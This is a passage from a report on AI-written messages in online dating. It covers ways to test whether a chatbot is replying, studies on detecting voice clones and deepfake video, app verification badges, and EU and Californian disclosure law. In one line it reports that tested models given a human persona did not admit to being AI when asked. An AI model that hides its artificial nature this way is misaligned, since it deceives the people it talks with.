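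The wording of the question matters too. A man who pastes in every reply from a chatbot can truthfully say no to "Are you a bot?", and so can a human scammer. "Did you use AI to write that?" is better, but a man who had ChatGPT fix his grammar may sincerely think that doesn't count. To find out whether he reads her messages himself or lets something answer for him, his match would have to ask exactly that, which is an odd question after three days of chatting. She might get more honest answers by mentioning that she once used ChatGPT for an opening line, though that is a guess.

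### Testing him in the chat

If she doesn't trust his answer, she can send a message that a program and a person would handle differently. Robert Epstein's random letters were a test of this kind, and the few judges who typed nonsense in the Turing tests were among the most accurate. An unattended model might answer gibberish as if it were an ordinary message, or obey an instruction that any man would question. But she would learn very little if it replied as a person might, for example by asking whether a cat had walked on her keyboard.

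Testing local knowledge seems more natural, because a question like which end of the market has the good dumplings would pass as flirting. But a model may well answer correctly, and a man who recently moved to the city may not be able to. Such questions are better at catching someone who lives on another continent than a chatbot, so they mostly help a match judge whether the account is genuine.

Referring back to earlier messages can mislead a match in a different way. She might ask, "Did I tell you what my sister said?" to test whether he has been paying attention. A model given the whole conversation can answer correctly, while a tired man chatting with four women may not remember. The test works best against a man who pastes only her latest message into the model and sends the reply without reading it. Even when a model makes a mistake, people tend to excuse it, as the WhatsApp participants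 did when theirs forgot a name.

All of these tricks depend on nobody reading her message before the reply goes out. A man who copies each message into ChatGPT reads it first, at least in passing. When he sees random letters, he types "you ok?" himself, then goes back to pasting once she returns to talking about her job. She has correctly detected a person, but she still can't tell who wrote the earlier messages or who will write the next one.

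A cleverer trick wouldn't help a match tell, because the man she is chatting with can choose to answer any message himself, and his words and the model's reach her through the same text box. To learn how he talks without help, she has to move to a setting where pasting is awkward.

### Hearing his voice

A phone call is the obvious next step, and VICE suggests one too. While it lasts, she knows that someone is present, and she hears how he talks when he has only a second or two to think. He can rehearse for it, as the man who recited monologues to Jackie seems to have done, but her replies are harder to prepare for.

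That assumes the voice is a person's. A *voice clone* is synthetic speech made from a recording of a particular person to imitate their voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 American speakers with a commercial service, ElevenLabs, and played the results to 604 people in two experiments. In one, listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, the typical listener said "same person" about 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices.

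A match on a first call has never heard the man before, so she has nothing to compare his voice with. The other experiment is closer to her position, because its 300 participants heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues also tested generic AI voices, which don't imitate anyone in particular. They ran three experiments with 50 British listeners each, mixing 40 human voices with generic voices, clones, or both. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues played the same human voices and clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. In the largest test, an online game described in *Eroding Trust in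 Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people judged speech from 138 systems.

| Test | Real voices judged real | AI voices judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67% | 61% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 81% | 59% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 42% |
| Lavan and colleagues, both kinds together | 72% | 61% of generic voices, 30% of clones |
| Ivory and colleagues, clones | 56% | 51% |
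| Müller and Choong, all systems | 64% | 71% |

Generic voices are easier to recognise than clones, but this does little to help the match, because someone faking a dater can use a clone of any believable voice. Lavan and colleagues used about four minutes of recordings per speaker to make their clones. Müller and Choong's overall figure also combines results from different systems. Players caught only 61% of the speech from commercial services, which are the easiest to get.

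Listeners also can't rely on feeling sure. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, confidence helped indicate who was right about faces but not about voices. Advice about what to listen for is contradictory. Ivory and colleagues found that people who attended to breathing were slightly more accurate, but the clips came from Lavan and colleagues, who had edited out the breaths. In Barrington and colleagues' study, the worst performers often relied on breathing as a cue.

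Practice helps people recognize AI speech a little. Müller and Choong's players learned the answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% for people who had played more than 15. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of labelled examples. The listeners' brain responses to human and AI speech became more distinct, but their answers hardly improved.

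Listeners did worst in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), which used the openings of scam calls. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, and most of them took five of the eight human recordings for AI. But the experiment used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so one stilted reader could account for much of that result.

### A clip and a conversation

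Nearly all of these listeners heard only a sentence or two, chosen in advance. Barrington and colleagues' clips averaged about five seconds. Their listeners did better with longer clips, and better with answers to open questions than with sentences read from a script. In a small follow-up with 30 people, typical accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions, which daters do on a first call anyway. The evidence is provisional because the unscripted clips also tended to be longer.

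To hold a whole call, a machine has to converse, and in 2025 machines were much worse at conversing than at reading a sentence aloud. *Human or Machine?* tested nine systems that listen and answer in speech, and judges took them for human in 7% to 31% of trials. The systems followed the conversation well enough, but their rhythm and intonation gave them away, as did a lack of "um" and of vague words such as "probably". People who were very familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, while the least familiar were right 64% of the time.

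Those judges heard recordings of 20 to 60 seconds and couldn't join the conversation. The researchers had also left out many human dialogues in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems couldn't yet do that. A match on a live call can interrupt, so she may have had a better chance than the judges of detecting those systems. But they were last year's systems, and speech technology changes quickly, so current ones may not have the same weaknesses.

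None of this matters for a man who pastes his messages from ChatGPT, because he will speak in his own voice. But his match may notice that he sounds nothing like his messages.

The memory test that failed in text also works better on a call. If she mentions her sister, he has to remember what she wrote about her or scroll back through their messages while he talks. A man who read everything and let the model phrase his replies will probably pass, and he should, because he followed the conversation. One who pasted her messages in without reading them will probably fail. Some honest men who are bad with names will probably fail too, but the test no longer gives the model an advantage.

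### Seeing his face

A video call lets a match check the other person's face against their photos, which a phone call doesn't allow. But scam workers already make short video calls with face-swapping software. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough to replace a face in real time.

People seem to be getting worse at spotting fake videos as the fakes improve. In *DF26* (2026), people labelling five-second clips with the sound off recognised 70% to 75% of the fakes from two older collections but only 53% of the newest ones. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, and were equally confident about both. The University of Florida (2026) reports a study in which people were right about two-thirds of the time with videos but did no better than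 chance with photos.

All of these were recorded clips, and a live call could be easier or harder to judge. A call lasts longer than five seconds, has sound, and gives the caller no chance to discard a bad take, but the caller can blame almost any glitch on a poor connection. The viewers in these studies also knew they were looking for fakes. In an early pilot, *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, students watched a deepfaked lecturer without warning, and none of their comments suggested that they suspected manipulation.

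A popular tip is to ask the caller to turn his head or pass a hand in front of his face, because face-swapping software may struggle with unusual angles and anything that covers the face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested such gestures in 108 live sessions with two face-swapping tools. Some helped, and others helped little or not at all. The test used software to detect the swaps, so a person watching on a phone screen might still miss a swap that a gesture exposed to the software.

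Looking for flaws in the video is a bad way to spot a face swap. Viewers in *DF26* caught about half of the newest fakes and doubted about a quarter of the real videos. If two callers in 100 were using a face swap, viewers that accurate would catch about one of them and wrongly suspect about 25 of the 98 honest callers.

Face swaps make sense for organised fraud, where one victim's savings can justify the effort. They make much less sense for a dater who hopes to meet the match in person soon, so the dater's willingness to appear on a video call is informative even if the match can't spot a fake.

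As an invented example, suppose that five matches in 100 are automated accounts and that four of those five make an excuse when she suggests a call. Of the 95 real people, 30 would also rather not. A refusal then raises the chance that she is dealing with an automated account from 5% to 12%, and an acceptance lowers it to 1.5%. So an acceptance is somewhat reassuring, but a refusal is only weak evidence that the account is automated. Even an acceptance wouldn't be reassuring on a service like the one Anthropic described, which employed people to take the video calls.

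### Meeting him

Meeting is the only check that answers the question about the account more or less completely, because she can see that he exists. Within an hour or so, she also has a fair idea of what he is like to talk to. She can check whether he was present in the earlier chat, as she could on a phone call, but meeting works better because he can't scroll back through her messages without her seeing. She can also compare how he talks with how he texts to judge whether he wrote the messages, though nerves can spoil the comparison.

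By then, though, she has already spent the week chatting. Kathryn Coduto, who teaches media science at Boston University, worries about people who have a great interaction with an AI and then find that the person "[is] not who they thought it was", VICE reports. VICE recommends meeting before a month of texting has gone by, which limits the loss. It would hardly matter who had written the messages if two people exchanged only ten before going for coffee.

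Meeting a stranger carries a safety risk that messaging does not, so a match first uses the chat to look for signs that he is pushy, contemptuous or unable to take no for an answer. If a model writes his messages, those signs may never appear, because chatbots are usually polite. Meeting early keeps her from getting attached to the chatbot's manners, but it also leaves her less time to notice how he behaves himself. She can reduce the danger by choosing a busy café and telling a friend where she is going, but she still won't know any more about him.

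One meeting doesn't settle the matter for good either. The woman who received the morning texts and the one in the Hungarian letter knew that their men were real, but they still had to wonder whether a language model had written the next message.

### What checking costs

Some checks are more insulting to an honest man than others. Inviting him to talk on the phone is an ordinary step in getting to know someone, and if he is genuine, they both gain a conversation. Sending him a line of random letters or asking him to wave a hand in front of his face has no purpose except to test whether he is deceiving her. A man who has just written four careful paragraphs about his father may also be offended if she asks whether AI wrote them.

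Calls are harder for some people than for others. A man who stammers, or who writes English far better than he speaks it, may refuse one without wanting to explain why. Some disabled daters use text because speech is difficult, so a match who requires a phone call as proof of humanity may rule them out by mistake.

More suspicion also doesn't reliably mean more fakes caught, and as fakes get better, people start to doubt real voices. Müller and Choong compared their game with one from 2021. Players' accuracy on fake voices had hardly changed, from 73% to 71%, but their accuracy on real voices had fallen from 73% to 64%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. Part of the change may come from the game itself, since the later version used better fakes and took some of its real recordings from newer collections. Lavan and colleagues saw the same effect within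 a single month. Listeners called 81% of the human recordings human when the alternatives were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the alternatives were clones.

According to VICE, half of the respondents in a Boston University survey thought dating apps had too many chatbots pretending to be people. If they act on that belief, honest daters may have to prove they are human more often, even if the belief is wrong.

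One could argue that daters have always had to look after themselves, and that a language model in the chat is one more thing for them to find out. Nobody certifies that a man is single or that he wants children, and people learn these things by asking, watching and sometimes getting hurt.

The comparison is fair for help with wording. A woman who wants to know whether he is as funny as his texts can call him, and she would have wanted to hear his voice eventually anyway. The comparison is less convincing when the question is whether he is reading and replying himself. Until recently, a sensible answer to what she had just written was good evidence that somebody had read it, so every reply served as a check. Now she has to check separately, and more than once, because a call on Wednesday can't show whether he switched on an agent on Thursday.

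A match who kept testing for a chatbot would be reasonably safe from an unattended one, but she would lose much of what she was protecting. She wanted to tell someone about her day without wondering whether he was there. Someone who tests every bottle of milk for water won't drink watered milk, but we wouldn't say that the dairy trade is honest or that her interest in buying milk is well protected. Calling early and meeting soon are sensible habits that limit how much she can lose, but she still has to take the days before the call on trust.

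## What platforms verify and what the law requires

Dating apps' checks on users and European law don't help a match much if the man she is chatting with pastes his replies from ChatGPT. The apps now check more of their users, and since August 2026 the law has required some AI systems to tell people that they are AI.

### What a badge shows

In Tinder's main check, Face Check, new users take a short video selfie, and the app checks that they are real people and that their faces match their profile photos. Those who pass get a Photo Verified badge, according to Identity Week. By October 2025, Tinder required the check of new users in seven countries and California and planned to add more US states, according to Match Group's *Tinder to Expand Facial Verification Feature Across the U.S*. Bumble developed a similar check in 2016. It compares a user's profile pictures with a selfie the app requests,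 as Partnership on AI's *Love on the Mainframe* describes.

These checks make it harder to use someone else's photos on a dating profile. But the selfie shows only who was holding the phone when it was taken. The user sends messages afterwards, and the app doesn't check who or what wrote them.

An identity document ties the account to a legal name and date of birth. According to The Verge's *Tinder will make its ID Verification option available to all users*, Tinder has offered this check since 2019 in Japan, where users typically upload a passport or licence. A name could help the police find a man who has defrauded his match, but it is not evidence that he wrote the messages himself.

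The newest check is *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that an account belongs to a real, unique human. Tinder gets its version from World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. The user installs World's app, visits an Orb, a device that scans his iris, and links the World ID he receives to his Tinder account. Tinder receives proof that a unique human is behind the account, but not the scan itself, and adds a Verified Human badge to his profile. After a pilot in Japan, Tinder made the optional badge available worldwide in April 2026, according to Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* (2026).

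Uniqueness checks help most against people who run many accounts, because someone who wants fifty badges should have to find fifty people willing to have their eyes scanned. They help less against automated chat, because one genuine account can hold many conversations. Aleksandr Zhadan, a Moscow developer, claimed to have automated his Tinder chats with thousands of women. He is a real person, so he could have earned every badge described here and still used his program to chat.

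InsideHook's *Does the Future of Dating Apps Involve Retinal Scans?* quotes Yoel Roth, Match Group's head of trust and safety, as saying that World ID would help users "know the person on the other end is real". This is accurate if it means that the account has a real owner, but a match could easily take it to mean that the owner is writing the messages, which the World ID badge can't show.

Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World is working with two software companies, Okta and Vercel, on tools that would verify that a real human had approved certain actions by an AI system. A dating app could use such a tool to ask a user to confirm each reply before an agent sends it. The confirmation would show that somebody had approved the reply, but not that he had read the message it answered. A user who had to confirm fifty replies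 a week would probably stop reading them.

### What the apps do about AI-written messages

Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, told Bloomberg that if people use "off-platform coaching", "there's not much we can do about that". This is a narrower claim than The Next Web's headline, in which the dating apps say they cannot stop AI-written messages. Rascoff also said that the company hadn't focused on the issue enough yet.

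Rascoff is right that Tinder can't see what a user asks ChatGPT, but it can see what reaches its own text box. An app can detect when a user pastes a message instead of typing it. However, he may have copied the message from a translation app or his own notes, and a user who knew about the check could retype the text. Match Group already shows a prompt called "Are You Sure?" before some messages go out, meant to encourage more respectful behaviour. The company could as easily remind users that their matches expect to hear from them, although a user who has decided to paste everything would ignore the reminder.

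According to The Next Web, Match, Hinge and Bumble have policies against AI-manipulated photos but none that prohibit AI-generated messages. Bumble doesn't screen for AI-written text, and no dating app has deployed detection software. The lack of screening is defensible because many detectors perform badly on short texts. Having no rule about programs that answer matches while their users sleep is harder to justify, since writing a rule would be easier than detecting violations of it. Hinge's chief executive, Jackie Jantos, said that the company doesn't want to be "overly prescriptive" but that "it's really important for humans to be humans".

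The apps also offer their own writing help. Fortune (2025) reported that Tinder had an AI chatbot that could write messages to potential matches. Justin McLeod, then Hinge's chief executive, wanted to keep AI in a "coaching" role, and the app's coach comments on the profile answers users write. Hinge's conversation starters go a little further by suggesting what to say to a particular person. Coffee Meets Bagel suggests topics based on a user's profile and the chat, and the company told CNA that 90% of its users leave the feature on. Its head of product said that many of them rewrite a suggestion in their own voice before sending it.

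Grindr has gone further towards delegation. KSL reports that it has been piloting conversations in which two users' bots vet a possible date before the people talk. If both people know about this, neither is deceived, and it may save them time. Deception becomes possible if one person takes over from their bot and the other doesn't. Grindr also plans an AI "wingman" by 2027 that will help write messages, according to *Cupid's new helper*.

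### Selling help to one side of a chat

A company that sells writing help has a reason not to check closely for AI-written messages. Axios reported that 74% of young singles in a Match Group survey said they used ChatGPT, so if an app has no writing tool, its users may go to OpenAI for help instead. Labeling every suggested message would benefit the match, but it would make the tool less attractive to the sender, who decides whether to use it.

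The woman who receives AI-written messages is also a customer, and often she uses AI to write her own. The Fledge.Love survey found that people preferred sending an agent to hearing from one. An app could therefore sell her both a tool that writes her messages and a badge that reassures her about other people's, and each product would make the other more useful to sell.

Companies have some commercial reason to protect recipients. CNA reports that Cleo Chua, whose match used AI to write to her, no longer uses dating apps. In Coffee Meets Bagel's survey, 77% of the Singapore professionals worried that AI would make dating feel less authentic. But a company can count every use of a writing tool, while it may never learn why someone like Chua left, so it can easily underrate the harm without meaning to.

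There is also a decent argument for built-in tools. An app can track which of its own suggestions a user has sent, so it could limit them, tell the match about them, or offer only comments on the user's drafts. It can't do any of this once the user switches to ChatGPT. The argument would be more persuasive if the apps told matches about these suggestions.

### Who must tell whom in Europe

The European Union's AI Act places most of the duty to inform people on *providers*, the companies or people who develop an AI system and offer it, or put it into use, under their own name. Under Article 50(1), the provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must learn this no later than the first interaction.

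The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems but did not change this date, as the law firms COBALT (2026) and Goodwin (*Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026) both emphasise. The only transparency delay is for the separate duty to make AI output machine-readable as such, which systems already on the market have until 2 December to meet, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

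The Act sets separate duties for *deployers*, who use an AI system under their own authority. Its definition excludes people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, and this exclusion applies to nearly everyone looking for a date.

How far the provider's duty protects a match depends on what counts as direct interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude cases where a person passes on the AI's output, such as a customer service worker who uses AI to help write replies. But a company can't escape the duty just because a human could have stepped in. If a service mixes AI replies with human ones, it must disclose the AI replies unless humans have "properly reviewed" and sent them. This is close to the distinction between a dater who gets help with wording and an account where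 no person takes part in the chat.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They are still the best available indication of how regulators will read it.

### California's rule about bots

California holds whoever uses the bot responsible. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity and knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The purpose of the deception must be to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

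Someone who uses a bot to get a date usually isn't after money or votes. According to the summary of the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025), the law also defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts aren't a person's. A man's account might fall outside that definition if he swipes and arranges dates himself, even if a program does most of his chatting.

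AB 410 would have revised the law and added a definition of generative AI, but a committee held the bill back in August 2025. That October, California passed a law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025). Companion chatbots are a related but different problem, because the match in a dating chat believes she is getting to know the account's owner.

The law on sexual consent may matter more once two people meet. Douglas Zytko, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan-Flint, told KSL that misleading AI content could misinform someone's decision to become intimate. He also pointed out that there is no universal definition of informed consent to sex or intimacy, so it is unclear which misrepresentations would invalidate consent.

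### A man who pastes from ChatGPT

The man from the start of this report copies every message into ChatGPT and pastes back the answer. If he and his match live in Lisbon, OpenAI has to make sure he knows he is using AI, which he does. It doesn't have to tell her, because she never deals with ChatGPT directly. He doesn't have to tell her either, because he is using it for personal reasons.

Removing the exemption for personal use wouldn't change this. A deployer's duties under Article 50 cover emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes, and text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, so they wouldn't apply to a private joke about playlists. The exemption matters more for photographs. If the man with the AI-made pictures of Mykonos had used them professionally in the EU, he would probably have had to label them as deepfakes.

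It also makes no obvious difference whether he reads what he pastes. The proper review requirement applies to companies whose services mix AI and human replies, and he is copying the replies from a chatbot himself. The dating app has no duty under Article 50 either, since it only transmits his messages. The Commission strongly encourages such platforms to preserve AI markings and help people detect AI content, but it can't fine them if they don't.

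If the pair lived in San Francisco, California's bot law wouldn't help her, because he operates the account himself and isn't selling anything. In either city, these rules don't require anyone to tell her that she is chatting with a language model.

### An app that chats for him

If a dating app user installs another company's agent to log in to his account and answer his matches, that company has a duty to those matches in the EU. The Commission lists agents that manage correspondence among its examples, and it wants agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. A message such as "I'm an AI assistant replying for Tom" would disclose both.

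A general-purpose agent that can operate any website may not be designed for dating. Its provider can't know in advance whom it will write to, so the Commission expects the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. Providers must also make sure that a system discloses what it is when asked. None of the models that Gressel and colleagues tested with a human persona did so, but those tests took place before the rule applied.

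Whether the law covers a dating tool depends largely on how it sends messages. An agent that sends its reply after ten seconds unless the user stops it is surely covered, because the user merely has the option to intervene, while an app that waits for the user to read a draft and press send probably isn't. If the user presses send fifty times without reading, the answer depends on what "properly reviewed" means. For published text, which comes under a different part of Article 50, the Commission says that review means deliberately examining the substance and that a spell-check isn't enough. Under a similar standard, pressing send without reading wouldn't count as review in a dating chat, though a regulator would struggle to prove that the user hadn't read the message.

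The exemption for personal use covers deployers, but the Commission treats an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. If the same reasoning applied to individuals, a man who wrote his own program, as Zhadan did, might have to disclose it, while someone who pasted messages from ChatGPT would not. Regulators seem unlikely to pursue many hobbyists.

In California, the agent might make the account count as a bot, but the law applies only if the bot has a commercial or electoral purpose. A scammer's bot that steers people towards a fake investment is more likely to meet that test. However, the scammer is already committing fraud, so a disclosure rule is unlikely to change his behaviour.

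### A dating app's own agent

The match has the strongest protection when the dating app itself provides the agent. If Fledge.Love launched the agent from its survey in the EU, it would be the provider and would also control the chat window. It would have to tell the match in that window, by the agent's first message, that she is chatting with an AI. The Commission rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, as well as vague ones such as "Services on this website use AI".

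According to the Commission's guidelines, people who know that chatbots exist don't necessarily recognise one, and the exception for obvious cases applies only when almost no doubt remains. The app therefore couldn't claim the exception on the grounds that everybody knows about chatbots by now. The Turing tests give the Commission good reason to take this view. Under the guidelines, one notice may also not be enough where people might form an emotional attachment. The example given is AI companions, but a dating agent that chats warmly for a week seems to call for reminders too.

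It is less clear whether the duty covers bot-to-bot conversations like Grindr's. The duty doesn't cover exchanges between machines whose output isn't intended to reach a person. If the app uses the conversation only to calculate whether two people suit each other, the duty probably doesn't apply. If the app shows them the conversation or lets one of them join in, the exclusion is harder to rely on.

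The same app can avoid the duty to give notice by suggesting replies for the user to send, instead of having an agent message matches directly. It needs no notice even if the user accepts every suggestion. A company that finds notices bad for business therefore has a reason to build the version that only suggests replies.

California's law might cover the studio that Anthropic investigated if its personas were there to make customers spend money. Somebody would have to prove that the studio intended to mislead customers and knowingly deceived them. In the EU, ordinary consumer law prohibits traders from misleading customers about a service's main characteristics, so it could also apply to a service advertised as fully human.

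### What a workable rule would need

California already requires a disclosure for recorded phone calls that is similar to what a dating match might want. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, before an automatic dialling device plays its message, a live human voice must explain the nature of the call, identify the business and ask whether the person consents to hear the recording. The person can then hang up before the recording starts.

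A rule for dating chats could similarly apply whenever a program sends replies that no person has chosen. The company running the program should have to disclose this, because it knows when the program is on and the user may want to hide it. The dating app would have to provide a label that the user can't remove, and accept it from outside programs as well as its own. The label should appear each time the program takes over. If the match asks whether she is talking to a program, it should have to say yes.

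Writing help would not need an automatic label under this rule, but an app could still forbid users to lie about it when a match asks. The app could rarely prove that someone lied about using ChatGPT, though it has records of the suggestions its own tools made. The ban would at least make clear to users that a false answer is a violation and not just rude.

Enforcement is the most serious difficulty, because honest companies would label their agents but scammers and people with home-made programs wouldn't. If 20 of 100 chats are automated and companies label 12 of those, 8 of the remaining 88 are automated. The rule has then cut the chance that an unlabelled chat is automated from 20% to about 9%. But a match who starts to treat a missing label as proof of a human may be easier to deceive than she was before.

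Users could also evade the rule by replacing the agent with a chatbot and pasting in its messages themselves. The rule would still have partly worked, because a man who copies and pastes each message is at least at his phone and has probably seen what his match wrote. A label on all writing help would work less well, because users could avoid it by switching from the app's own tool to ChatGPT, and it might appear on so many honest chats that people stopped noticing it. The Commission warns about this effect, which it calls "banner blindness".

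Privacy is a reason to put the duty on the company that runs the agent, because it can know that its own program wrote a message without scanning anyone's chats. A platform that tried to find every unlabelled agent would have to analyse private chats or demand repeated biometric checks. With World's system, Tinder doesn't hold iris scans, but users still have to let an Orb scan their eyes. Someone who hasn't told his family he is gay may also reasonably not want to give a dating app his passport.

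Mr Wong, who told CNA that he is a "nervous texter", would have nothing to disclose under this rule. The Commission's guidelines also exclude automated translation and text completion from the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. People who rely on writing help could still object that any rule will make matches suspicious of them, and this one would burden a disabled user who hands the whole chat to an agent. A plain "automated reply" label would let that user avoid giving a reason, but some matches would stop answering when they saw it.
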